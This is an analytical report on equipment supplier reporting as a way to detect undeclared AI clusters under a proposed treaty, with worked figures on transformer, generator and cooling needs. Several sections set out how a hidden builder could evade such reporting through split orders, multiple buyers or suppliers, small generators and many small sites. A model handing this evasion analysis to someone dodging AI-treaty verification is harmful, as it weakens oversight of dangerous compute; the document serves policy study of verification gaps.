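# Split orders, used equipment and utility spares as ways around equipment supplier reporting for AI clusters

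## What is equipment supplier reporting, and who would want to avoid it?

Equipment supplier reporting, or supplier reporting for short, is a proposed requirement that makers and sellers of heavy electrical equipment tell a public authority about certain orders and the buyers who placed them. It is meant to reveal undeclared AI clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips that work together to train or run AI models. Besides chips, a cluster needs transformers, switchgear, cooling plant and sometimes its own generators, and the companies that sell these keep records of who bought them. A builder who obtained the chips secretly might still appear in those records.

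A company or state has a reason to avoid such reports only if declaring a cluster brings some disadvantage. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create one. According to Rahman's summary in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the treaty would ban initial training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip). It would also require registration and monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips). In this report, a hidden builder is a company or state that builds an AI cluster without declaring it.

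### From the grid to the chip

A power line loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current it carries, and the same power needs less current at a higher voltage. Grids therefore move electricity over long distances at tens or hundreds of kilovolts. Chips run at about one volt, so much of the heavy equipment at a data center is there to lower the voltage. For three-phase power, the current in each conductor is roughly I = P / (√3 × V), so 100 megawatts takes about 420 amperes per conductor at 138 kilovolts and about 120,000 at 480 volts. This is why a site brings power in at high voltage and steps it down as close to the chips as it can.

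A large power transformer, in a substation at the edge of the site, first lowers the grid's voltage to a medium voltage, commonly between 10 and 35 kilovolts. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, usually with a rating of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. A megawatt of load needs slightly more than one MVA of transformer capacity, because some of the current in an alternating-current system does no useful work. A smaller site can connect to the utility's local medium-voltage network, so its builder doesn't need to buy a large power transformer.

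Switchgear is the set of circuit breakers, switches and protective relays between one stage and the next. It cuts the current when something fails, and operators use it to isolate a section for repair or to switch from the grid to a generator. A unit transformer, a standard product of a few MVA, then feeds part of a building at a few hundred volts. Smaller power supplies inside the hall handle the remaining conversion.

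A site with its own power station can manage with a smaller grid connection or none. A gas turbine burns fuel to spin a shaft, which drives a generator that sends power to the site's switchgear. An aeroderivative turbine is a gas turbine based on an aircraft engine. Both kinds need gas, so the builder also leaves evidence in the form of a fuel contract or a pipeline connection.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools the water circulating through the halls and releases the heat outdoors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that how distinctive this equipment looks depends on the size of the site. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 megawatts, typically has large water-cooled chillers and cooling towers. At 1,000, builders more often use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals,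 hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten are concerned with what a satellite can pick out, but suppliers' order records have the same weakness, because the authority can learn very little from an order for a chiller that would fit a hospital.

### What a report would contain, and when it would fall due

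The proposals discussed below do not include a reporting form. A usable report would have to name the seller, the buyer and the buyer's beneficial owner, meaning the person or body that ultimately controls the buyer. It would also give the type of equipment, its rating, the quantity, the serial numbers, the order and delivery dates, the delivery address and the stated use. The address lets the authority compare purchases with declared sites. Serial numbers matter later, when equipment is resold on the secondary market.

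The stated-use field has some value even though a buyer can lie in it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a case from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Syria's atomic energy authority bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria later told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The IAEA noted the mismatch in its report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. However, the IAEA learned about the site from Western intelligence agencies, not from the paperwork, and only after Israel had bombed it.

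A reporting threshold determines which sales a supplier must report. The authority can apply it to a single unit, an order, a buyer's total for a year, or the total delivered to one site, and the choice matters a good deal. Suppose a builder wants 100 MVA of capacity at one site and buys it as forty unit transformers of 2.5 MVA each, in eight orders of five. Two companies place four orders each within the same year. This case and the limits in the table are invented.

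| Threshold | Illustrative limit | Figure to compare with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit | 10 MVA | 2.5 MVA | No report |
| Per order | 20 MVA | 12.5 MVA | No report |
| Per buyer per year | 60 MVA | 50 MVA for each company, or 100 MVA if the rule counts both as one buyer | No report, unless the rule joins the two companies |
| Per site | 60 MVA | 100 MVA | Report, provided the delivery addresses are true |

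A rule that treats the two companies as one buyer is called an aggregation rule, because it adds related purchases together before comparing the total with the threshold. The four designs differ in how much work they take to apply. A seller can apply a per-unit threshold by reading the nameplate and a per-order threshold by reading the invoice, but cannot apply a yearly threshold to a buyer who also shops elsewhere. The authority would have to total that buyer's purchases itself. It would need records of small sales too, so a duty that began with a few big orders would spread to much of the trade.

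A per-site threshold comes closest to measuring what the authority wants to know. It is also the hardest for a seller to apply honestly, because equipment often goes to a contractor's yard or a distributor's warehouse before it reaches the site where it will run.

### Where the idea comes from

Intelligence agencies have long watched trade in nuclear-relevant goods, and the 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to inform an oversight body of a wide range of such purchases. Baker applies this practice to AI in an appendix on how inspectors might verify a country's declared stock of AI chips. He lists monitoring the procurement of equipment for building and operating data centers, along with satellite images and inspections at suspect locations. He offers the scheme to show that verification could work with familiar methods, not as a policy suggestion. His history of nuclear inspections gives some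 reason not to expect too much of routine reporting, since the IAEA learned of undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. Some of those tips may have relied on purchase records, but it is unclear from public accounts how often.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include customs data among ten verification methods. Governments would look for imports of critical hardware and equipment well beyond what a region's declared facilities need. The paper cites the precedent of Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks defence exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. It also proposes that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. It notes that local manufacture could get around customs monitoring, and shell corporations could get around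 financial monitoring. Its main example is a surge in chip imports, but the customs gap is wider for transformers, since one sold by a domestic factory to a domestic buyer never crosses a border. Supplier reporting would fill that gap because the seller would have to report the sale wherever the buyer is.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest ranking of verification methods, and supplier information is well down the list. The six main layers are security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. "Information from data center suppliers" is one of 15 supplementary mechanisms and gets two sentences of explanation. Baker and colleagues write that suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal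 hidden sites, because data centers contain many specialised components besides chips. They class all 15 mechanisms as supplementary because each is either too narrow to complete any part of the verification task or plainly open to circumvention even if done well.

They add, however, that getting around a weak mechanism can expose the evader to a stronger one. For example, a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites must hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees may talk. Equipment orders carry the same risk, because every additional supplier or intermediary adds people who know something. Baker and colleagues count supplier staff among potential whistleblowers.

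Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of new chips, and detecting hidden capacity that already exists. Acquisition controls can work for AI chips because very few firms make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Nobody proposes to withhold ordinary transformers from everyone who might misuse them, so supplier reporting belongs with detection. It would let the sale go ahead but leave a record that could help reveal hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposed regimes has separate rows for tracking chip production, illegal chip trade and power consumption, but none for orders of electrical equipment. Sales records appear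 only as one item in a list of information sources.

States may also resist sharing information about their equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see real promise in checking a country's declared data centers against information about its electrical infrastructure, since a large unexplained load would suggest that the country had left one out. But a register showing where every large transformer went would also be useful to anyone planning to attack the grid. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could feed their data into a secure computing system that returns only the answer to an agreed question, though they warn that repeated, cleverly chosen questions could still reveal more than intended.

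### The case for tracking chips instead

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give three reasons for following AI chips from the factory onward instead of hoping to find secret data centers.

The sites that matter may be too small to find. Distributed training, which lets chips in separate places work on one model, could allow twenty sites of 5,000 H100 chips each to match a single site of 100,000, with some loss of efficiency. Each of the twenty would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a load of that size is a useful signal, since about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They also cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times more computation per watt each year. If that rate held, the computing power that needs 6 megawatts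 today would need about 1.5 megawatts in three years (6 divided by 1.6³). A supplier-reporting threshold fixed in MVA would therefore let clusters with more computing power go unreported each year unless the authority kept lowering it.

They also point out that chips are much closer to what is being regulated. They quote a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI. The building boom since then has probably reduced that share, but the objection is even stronger for electrical equipment, which factories, hospitals and utilities also buy. Their last reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants to watch. Heavy electrical equipment has no comparable bottleneck, and it also has a used market.

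These are good arguments for the order of priorities but weaker ones against supplier reporting altogether, and Scher and Thiergart do not use them that way. They conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data center construction, and that a focus on data centers may be enough in less adversarial settings, such as domestic regulation. Chip tracking would also begin after many chips have already been sold. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who think closer work would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Tracking new production would not locate those chips. A builder who already holds them still has to power and cool them, so an equipment order might be the best remaining lead.

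How much a supplier report adds depends on the size of the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs specialised infrastructure such as large transmission lines. Satellites would probably find such a site anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that unconcealed facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single open-source analysis. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Supplier reports would add the most in that range, where a builder can disguise the building but still has to buy megawatts of equipment.

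### Legal status

As of October 2026, supplier reporting for AI appears to be only a proposal, with no known law in force that imposes it. The best evidence is indirect. In May 2026 Rahman listed the main compute rules that governments had enacted, and all of them fall on AI developers and their models:

- US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
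- The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million.

None of these requires a transformer factory or a turbine dealer to report a customer. However, the list is not a survey of energy, customs or export law, where a similar duty could exist under another name, and it leaves out anything enacted after May. The evidence therefore shows only that no such duty is known.

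### Three kinds of hidden builder

How much a future reporting duty could achieve depends heavily on who is trying to avoid it. A private firm has to buy from companies that answer to the government it is hiding from, so it must either keep each purchase below the thresholds or mislead the sellers about who is buying and why. A state with its own equipment makers can order them not to report, which leaves foreign authorities with records only of what that state imports. A state without such makers has to buy abroad, where suppliers, shippers and customs offices outside its control keep records of the sale.

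## How much power equipment does a hidden cluster need, and can it be bought in small units?

The amount of power equipment a hidden cluster needs depends on its size, regardless of who builds it. This section gives cluster sizes as IT load, which is the power used by the servers and networking alone. Cooling and electrical losses require additional power.

### From megawatts to chips

Estimates of how many chips a megawatt can run differ by roughly a third. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10 MW can run 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt each. Scher and Thiergart give about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Their figure is close to the rating of Nvidia's eight-chip server, which is 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, according to Pilz and Heim's survey of the data center industry, *Compute at Scale* (2023).

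Newer chips do more computing per watt. *EcoStruxure™ Reference Design 109*, a plan from the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric that customers can adapt, describes a hall of 3,456 Nvidia GB200 chips with an IT load of 7.4 megawatts. By the chip speeds Rahman lists, the hall equals about 7,850 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so each H100-equivalent takes about 0.94 kilowatts.

The table uses the range from 0.94 to 1.28 kilowatts. Its other rows are illustrative calculations, which assume that cooling and losses add 20% to the IT load and that the power factor is 0.95. The power factor is the ratio of useful power, in megawatts, to the MVA that the equipment must carry.

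| | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 7,800–10,600 | 78,000–106,000 | 780,000–1.06 million |
| Load of the whole site | 12 MW | 120 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Transformer capacity in use | 12.6 MVA | 126 MVA | 1,263 MVA |
| Unit transformers of 2.5 MVA, loaded to 80% | 7 | 64 | 632 |
| Current per conductor at 34.5 kilovolts | 210 amperes | 2,100 amperes | 21,100 amperes |

### The 100 MW reference case

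With 20% overhead, 100 MW of computing becomes a site load of 120 MW, or 126 MVA at a power factor of 0.95. A builder who takes power from the high-voltage grid could buy two large power transformers of at least 126 MVA each, so that either can carry the site if the other fails. The builder could instead buy three of about 63 MVA each, so that any two can carry it, and all three would fall below a reporting threshold of 100 MVA per unit. At the next stage, a 2.5 MVA unit transformer loaded to 80% carries 2 MVA, so the site needs 64 of them.

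Published designs suggest that 126 MVA is somewhat low. Schneider Electric expects its GB200 hall to use 12–15% more energy over a year than the computers alone, but transformers have to handle the hall's peak load, which is 10.5 MW, or 42% above the IT load. A Siemens reference design for Nvidia's next generation of hardware allows 136 MW for 100 MW of IT load. At the same power factor, that is 143 MVA, or 72 unit transformers.

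Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 101* (2016) has the most detailed public list of the rest of the equipment. It describes a site with 56 MW of IT load and a maximum demand of 80 MVA. The site has 36 identical rooms of 1.56 MW each, so a 100 MW version would have 65. The right-hand column scales the list up in proportion.

| Equipment | 56 MW design | Scaled to 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | 3 of 40 MVA | 3 of about 71 MVA |
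| Main medium-voltage switchgear assemblies | 3 | 6 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear assemblies in the buildings | 6 | 11 |
| Medium-voltage transfer switchboards | 36 | 65 |
| Unit transformers of 2.5 MVA | 36 | 65 |
| Backup generators of 2.5 MVA | 36 | 65 |
| Low-voltage switchboards for computers | 36 | 65 |
| Low-voltage switchboards for cooling | 36 | 65 |
| Cooling units | 252 | 455 |

The 65 unit transformers nearly match the 64 calculated above, but partly by coincidence. The 2016 design has a higher demand per megawatt of computing, which requires more transformers, but it loads them to 89% at that demand instead of 80%, which requires fewer.

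The design is also lean, with one transformer and one generator per room, because the intended customers are large internet companies whose software moves work elsewhere when a room fails. Schneider Electric's GB200 hall has more spare capacity. It has four 3 MW powertrains (complete chains of switchboards and battery backup) for the computers, any three of which are enough, and two 1.5 MW powertrains for cooling, either of which is enough. Fourteen such halls, enough for 103 MW of computing, would have 84 powertrains in total, and the computers alone would have 112 battery backup units of 1.5 MW each. A builder willing to accept some interruptions could leave out much of this equipment. Schneider Electric lists removing the backup generators as an option that does not significantly change the design's performance, so a reporting rule should not depend on a site with a grid connection ordering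 generators.

The cooling equipment a cluster needs depends heavily on its chips. The 2016 design cools 10-kilowatt racks with air. The GB200 racks draw up to 132 kilowatts each, and 87% of their heat leaves through liquid. The water in that liquid circuit is supplied at 37°C, which is warm enough for outdoor fluid coolers to remove the heat without refrigeration. Chillers handle only the rest of those racks' heat and the heat from the networking racks, which together come to about 1.9 of the hall's 7.4 MW, calculated from the rack ratings. A 100 MW site of the same design would therefore need chillers for about 25 MW and fluid coolers for about 75 MW. If suppliers reported only chillers, the cluster would appear to be about a quarter of its real size.

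### When small units can replace large ones

If a site takes power from the high-voltage grid, somebody has to provide at least one high-voltage transformer, however many unit transformers the site has. A transformer's high-voltage winding needs insulation and clearances to suit the voltage, even if little power passes through it. A unit transformer made for a 12-kilovolt supply therefore cannot connect to a 138-kilovolt line, and using 64 of them in parallel does not change that.

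The utility may buy the transformer that steps power down from the transmission grid. In Schneider Electric's 2016 design, the utility's ownership ends at the meter on the high-voltage side, so the data center's owner buys the three 40 MVA transformers. The Siemens design, however, takes its supply at medium voltage (34.5 kilovolts), so the power is stepped down from the transmission grid before it reaches the site. If the utility bought the transformer for this, the supplier would report the utility as the buyer and a substation as the address. The authority would then need the utility's connection records to work out which customer the transformer was for.

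A medium-voltage connection is practical at 100 MW but becomes awkward well before 1 GW. The 100 MW reference case draws about 2,100 amperes at 34.5 kilovolts. Schneider Electric rates its main busbars, the metal bars that carry current through the switchgear, for up to 2,500 amperes. The 1 GW site would need at least nine connections of that rating.

A site with its own generators may not need a high-voltage transformer, because turbines and large engines commonly generate at medium voltage and can feed the site's switchgear directly. The 2.5 MVA backup generators in the 2016 design produce 400 volts and connect on the computers' side of the unit transformer, so a room running on one of them needs neither a high-voltage transformer nor a unit transformer. Running 120 MW on diesel would burn about 780,000 litres a day, assuming 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so gas is the more plausible fuel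 for continuous use.

A reporting duty limited to transformers would therefore miss a site with enough generators of its own. Extending the duty only to turbines would still leave a large gap, because data centers also buy gas engines. Reuters reports that the Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä has booked about 3 GW of orders from US data centers for gas-engine power units.

Openly declared projects show how small the generators can be. Crusoe, a company that builds AI data centers, ordered 13 aeroderivative turbines of 50 MW each, for a total of 650 MW. Three of these turbines would cover the reference case. An equipment supplier told Reuters that developers who cannot get big turbines sometimes put more than 100 small ones on a single site, mixing models and brands.

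A planned plant in El Paso, Texas, would use much smaller units. Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026) reports that the McCloud plant would have 813 modular gas generators with a combined capacity of 366 MW, next to a data center owned by Meta. For its first five years, starting in 2027, the plant would supply only the data center and stay separate from the utility's transmission system. The data center is a 1 GW project, according to Inside Climate News' *Meta Wants Data Center in Sunny El Paso*. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, puts each generator's peak output at 450 kilowatts and says larger turbines would have taken up to three years to procure. At that size, the reference case would need 267 generators before any spares. A per-unit threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many backup generators for ordinary buildings.

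The developers in these cases had nothing to hide and chose small units because they could get them sooner. Buying an unusual number of small generators is therefore less suspicious in itself, because someone building a hidden cluster this way would look like any other customer who wanted power quickly.

### The price of small units

Small generators are not obviously more expensive to buy. City of El Paso's *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN* (2026), a statement asking the state regulator to refuse the plant, puts the plant's proposed cost at $551.8 million, or about $1.5 million per megawatt. Reuters quotes $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt for new turbines. The two figures may not cover the same items, so they do not show that small generators are cheaper, but they give no sign that small generators cost much more.

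Energy losses from using a lower voltage are a modest cost. Moving the same power through the same cable wastes 16 times as much energy at 34.5 kilovolts as at 138 kilovolts, though thicker and shorter cables reduce the loss. If the extra loss came to 1% of the 120 MW load, it would cost about $740,000 a year at an illustrative $70 per megawatt-hour. Pilz and Heim estimate that a large data center costs at least single-digit millions of dollars per megawatt per year to operate, which puts the 100 MW site at $100 million a year or more. The extra fuel that small generators need matters more. If they turned 40% of the gas's energy into electricity and a large combined-cycle plant turned 60% (again illustrative), they would burn 50% more gas, and the gas supplier would see the difference in its sales.

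Land is a bigger problem for a builder who wants to stay hidden. Cleanview reports that McCloud would occupy 31 acres. At the same density, 120 MW of similar generators would need about 10 acres, or 41,000 square metres. The GB200 design needs about 3,500 square metres of building for each 7.4 MW, so the halls for 100 MW would cover about 47,000 square metres. The generator yard would nearly double the size of the site.

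More generators also require more switchgear, since each needs its own circuit breaker and protective relays. The number that can share one set of busbars is limited, because every connected generator feeds current into a short circuit and the breakers must be able to interrupt the total. Schneider Electric addressed a version of this problem in the 2016 design by choosing transformers with enough impedance to keep the fault current on the medium-voltage network below 25,000 amperes. With hundreds of generators, the builder has to buy stronger breakers or divide the site into separate sections. Either choice makes the switchgear order larger or more unusual, so switchgear makers may be better placed than generator dealers to notice such a site.

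Maintenance brings technicians to the site. If each of the 267 generators needed four service visits a year (an invented figure), there would be about three visits a day. Three 50 MW turbines would need far fewer visits, though probably from more specialised staff.

Small units need less spare capacity, which offsets part of these costs. A builder with three 50 MW turbines must buy a fourth to cover the loss of one, for 200 MW in all. With 450-kilowatt generators, a 10% reserve means 27 more, for a total of about 132 MW. Adding up the ratings of everything delivered to a site would therefore overstate the size of a cluster that runs on a few large machines.

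### Several small sites instead of one

A builder can also split the cluster across several sites. Ten sites with 10 MW of computing each would need 12.6 MVA apiece, which is low enough for medium-voltage connections, so they would not need high-voltage transformers. They would still need most of the other equipment, including a total of 70 unit transformers instead of 64. A hundred sites with 1 MW each would need one unit transformer per site, or 100 in total.

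Keeping sites small also makes each one harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection weakens sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, based mainly on a classifier by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point at which satellites stop being useful could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open research.

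Cooling equipment is also a physical reason to expect a change at around this size, since cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A 10 MW cluster fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks out of place. Liquid-cooled clusters may not have towers, however. Schneider Electric's GB200 hall, at 7,850 H100-equivalents, has fluid coolers and air-cooled chillers where an older site might have had towers. That much outdoor equipment around a building of 3,500 square metres may still look odd, but an analyst would have to know what to look for.

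Electricity records also become less useful at small sizes, because more innocent customers draw similar amounts of power. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centers above 100 MW, another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These estimates are probably too low now. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a steady load around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A builder can stay out of the utility's records by generating power on site, but then has to buy generators. Supplier reports and utility records would each cover part of what the other misses.

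Spreading a cluster across sites makes its computing less efficient. Chips at separate sites train their own copies of a model and combine the results at intervals. The copies diverge in between, so some of the work is wasted when they merge. Rahman modelled this for sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents with ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and found that training cost about three times as much as in one central cluster. Efficiency fell from about 80% with two sites to 37% with 34. With connections of 1 gigabit per second, the hardware for the same amount of training cost less than half as much.

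How far this applies to ten sites of 10 MW is uncertain. Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies and with models of up to 16 billion parameters, so ten copies lie within the tested range but a frontier-sized model does not. Large sites also finish their work faster, so they need much faster links. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged it technically feasible to join 23 large data centers into a single 10 GW system with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Fibre on that scale would leave its own evidence in contracts and construction work.

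The largest real test that Rahman found gives some support to the optimistic view. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model by 20 participants over the internet, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing, with roughly 70 seconds of data exchange after each 20 minutes of work. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run of the same kind, was about 82%. These percentages measure only how long the chips were busy, not how much the model learned from each hour of work. The Covenant run also used less than a twentieth of the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

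The efficiency lost by spreading out helps the authority, because the builder has to buy more equipment to get the same result. If spreading out wasted 20% of the computing (an illustrative figure), matching a central 100 MW cluster would take 125 MW and 158 MVA of transformer capacity. If Rahman's threefold cost also applied to power, it would take 300 MW and about 380 MVA.

The sites that Rahman modelled are at the far extreme. Each has sixteen H100s, which draw about 20 kilowatts. An ordinary commercial supply can provide that, so the builder would not need to order any heavy equipment that suppliers could report. The builder could still be exposed through the chips and the people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an early summary of the same research, proposes that the treaty also limit the memory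 of unregistered clusters. This would nearly double the builder's costs and require five times as many sites. There could be tens of thousands of them, each needing visits from technicians who might report it.

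## What does splitting orders across suppliers and shell buyers achieve?

Spreading a cluster across many sites makes its computing less efficient, so someone building one secretly may prefer to keep it in one place and make the purchases look small. Order splitting means dividing one purchase into several so that each stays below a reporting threshold. How well it works depends mostly on which purchases the reporting rule adds together.

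The table applies four invented reporting rules to the 64 unit transformers of the 100 MW reference case, which total 160 MVA. Each rule requires a report once the figure reaches its limit.

| Illustrative rule | Most a builder can buy without a report | What it takes to buy all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MVA per order | 3 transformers per order (7.5 MVA) | 22 orders |
| 50 MVA per buyer per year at each supplier | 19 from each supplier (47.5 MVA) | One buyer and four suppliers |
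| 50 MVA per buyer per year across all suppliers | 19 for each buyer | Four buyers |
| 50 MVA per site | 19 for the site | Impossible at one site if the delivery addresses are true |

The per-order rule is the weakest, because one buyer can avoid it without leaving its usual supplier. The number of orders needed depends on the rule's exact wording. Four transformers come to exactly 10 MVA, so if the rule applied only to orders above 10 MVA, 16 orders would be enough to avoid reporting. The supplier has all of these orders in its books and could add them up in minutes, but the rule doesn't require it to.

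With a yearly limit at each supplier, the builder has to buy from four companies, which takes little extra effort. Each company then has a record of 40 MVA and no way of knowing about the other 120 MVA.

When the limit covers all suppliers, a single buyer can buy only 19 transformers and stay under it. The builder then needs four buyers or has to spread the orders over years. If the total restarted every January, one buyer could finish in a little over two years by starting in December. With a rolling twelve-month total, it would take three years, and chips bought at the start would be well behind the newest ones by then.

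Under the per-site rule, the total is more than three times the limit no matter who buys the equipment, so the builder has to either conceal where it goes or divide the cluster among several sites. Four sites with 25 MW of computing would each need 16 transformers, or 40 MVA, which is still below the limit. But each site would hold roughly 20,000 to 27,000 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most unconcealed sites of that size. To cover the sites that satellites may miss, the limit would have to be nearer 17.5 MVA, the combined rating of the seven transformers at a 10 MW site.

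### Why large equipment is harder to split

A buyer can't split a single machine across orders. Any one of the large power transformers in the reference case, rated at 126 or 63 MVA, exceeds all four limits. Five 40 MVA transformers, including one spare, would also be enough. Each would still exceed the per-order limit, and staying under the yearly limit across all suppliers would take five buyers instead of four. A 50 MW aeroderivative turbine comes to about 53 MVA at a power factor of 0.95, so it would also trigger a report by itself.

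If the thresholds were higher, a builder could still hide the total by ordering each machine from a different maker. Gas turbines offer the least room for this. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 26 manufacturers, but GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have about 66% of the world's manufacturing capacity, and BloombergNEF expects their share to reach roughly 70% by 2030. Argus Media reports that the same three companies have received about 90% of orders for heavy-duty turbines since 2015. Argus's figure is probably higher because BloombergNEF also counts industrial and aeroderivative turbines, which more companies make.

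The number of machines is also small. Bobby Noble of the US Electric Power Research Institute counted 846 gas turbines ordered worldwide in 2025, totaling 100.3 GW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. That is about 16 a week, averaging 119 MW each. An authority could read a report on every turbine and would not need a threshold. GE Vernova has only about 100 customers for gas generating equipment, a fifth of them data center operators, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*.

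However, the shortage is bringing in other sellers. BloombergNEF expects South Korea's Doosan Enerbility to more than double its capacity because of US orders. Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market, as Sonal Patel reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). The machine-written summary published with Caixin's *China’s Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) mentions a $182 million sale of turbine generators by the Chinese firm Yantai Jereh, its fourth US contract in about five months. A reporting duty should therefore apply to a type of equipment rather than a list of companies.

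The evidence on large power transformers is much weaker. PolicyRisk's *Large Power Transformers (LPTs) & Generator Step-Up Units*, a page in a supply-chain database, gives seven makers a combined 65% of supply, led by Hyundai Electric with 25% and Siemens Energy with 10%. It cites no sources for these shares and omits several companies that Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* lists as active in the US market, including Hyosung HICO, WEG, LS Electric and Turkey's Astor Enerji. PolicyRisk also attributes 10% of supply to China, while the Caixin summary gives Chinese firms 60% of world transformer capacity, presumably counting transformers of every size. These shares are too uncertain to base a rule on, but a builder probably has more makers to choose from for large transformers than for heavy-duty turbines.

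Supplier concentration for unit transformers is uncertain but almost certainly lower still. They are standard products that a smaller factory can make, and some makers of large power transformers sell them too. The builder in the worked example needs only four suppliers, so even a fairly concentrated market would have enough. Delivery time is a bigger constraint. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that analysts warn of multi-year queues for medium-voltage equipment.

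Acquisitions also reduce the number of independent sellers. GE Vernova has bought the half of the grid equipment maker Prolec GE that it did not already own, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*. One company can now have records of both a customer's turbine order and its transformer order.

### Designs, tests and deposits

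The specification for a large power transformer includes the grid voltage, the fault current it must survive and often the size and weight limits along the route to the site. If a builder ordered three transformers for one site from three makers, each maker would receive nearly the same specification, because the site determines these requirements.

Transformers that feed the same busbars share the load in inverse proportion to their impedance, a measure of how much voltage each loses under load. If two 63 MVA transformers together carry 126 MVA, and one has an impedance of 8% and the other 10% (illustrative figures), the first carries 126 × 10/18 = 70 MVA and the second 56 MVA, so the first runs 11% above its rating. The builder therefore has to ask every maker for matching impedances or keep the transformers on separate circuits. Unit transformers usually feed separate rooms, so they don't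 need to match as closely, though a builder would probably still want them to so that they can share spare parts.

Makers test each large machine before it leaves the factory, often with the customer's engineers watching, and the test report records the serial number and rating. They often deliver the machine too. *Form of Purchase Order*, drawn up in 2006 by the Texas power company TXU for steam turbines, sets one price for design, manufacture, factory testing and delivery to the site, so the seller has to know where the site is.

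The buyer also has to commit money years before delivery. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in August 2026 and was scheduling deliveries for 2031 (Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026). Buyers join such a queue by reserving a production slot. The Canadian firm Maxim Power had to pay a non-refundable deposit for a single turbine with a target delivery by 2030 (Maxim Power Corp., *Maxim Power reserves gas turbine for Prairie Lights*, 2026). For a much larger project in Ohio, GE Vernova collected more than half the value of its contract with SoftBank before delivering anything (Reuters, *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*).

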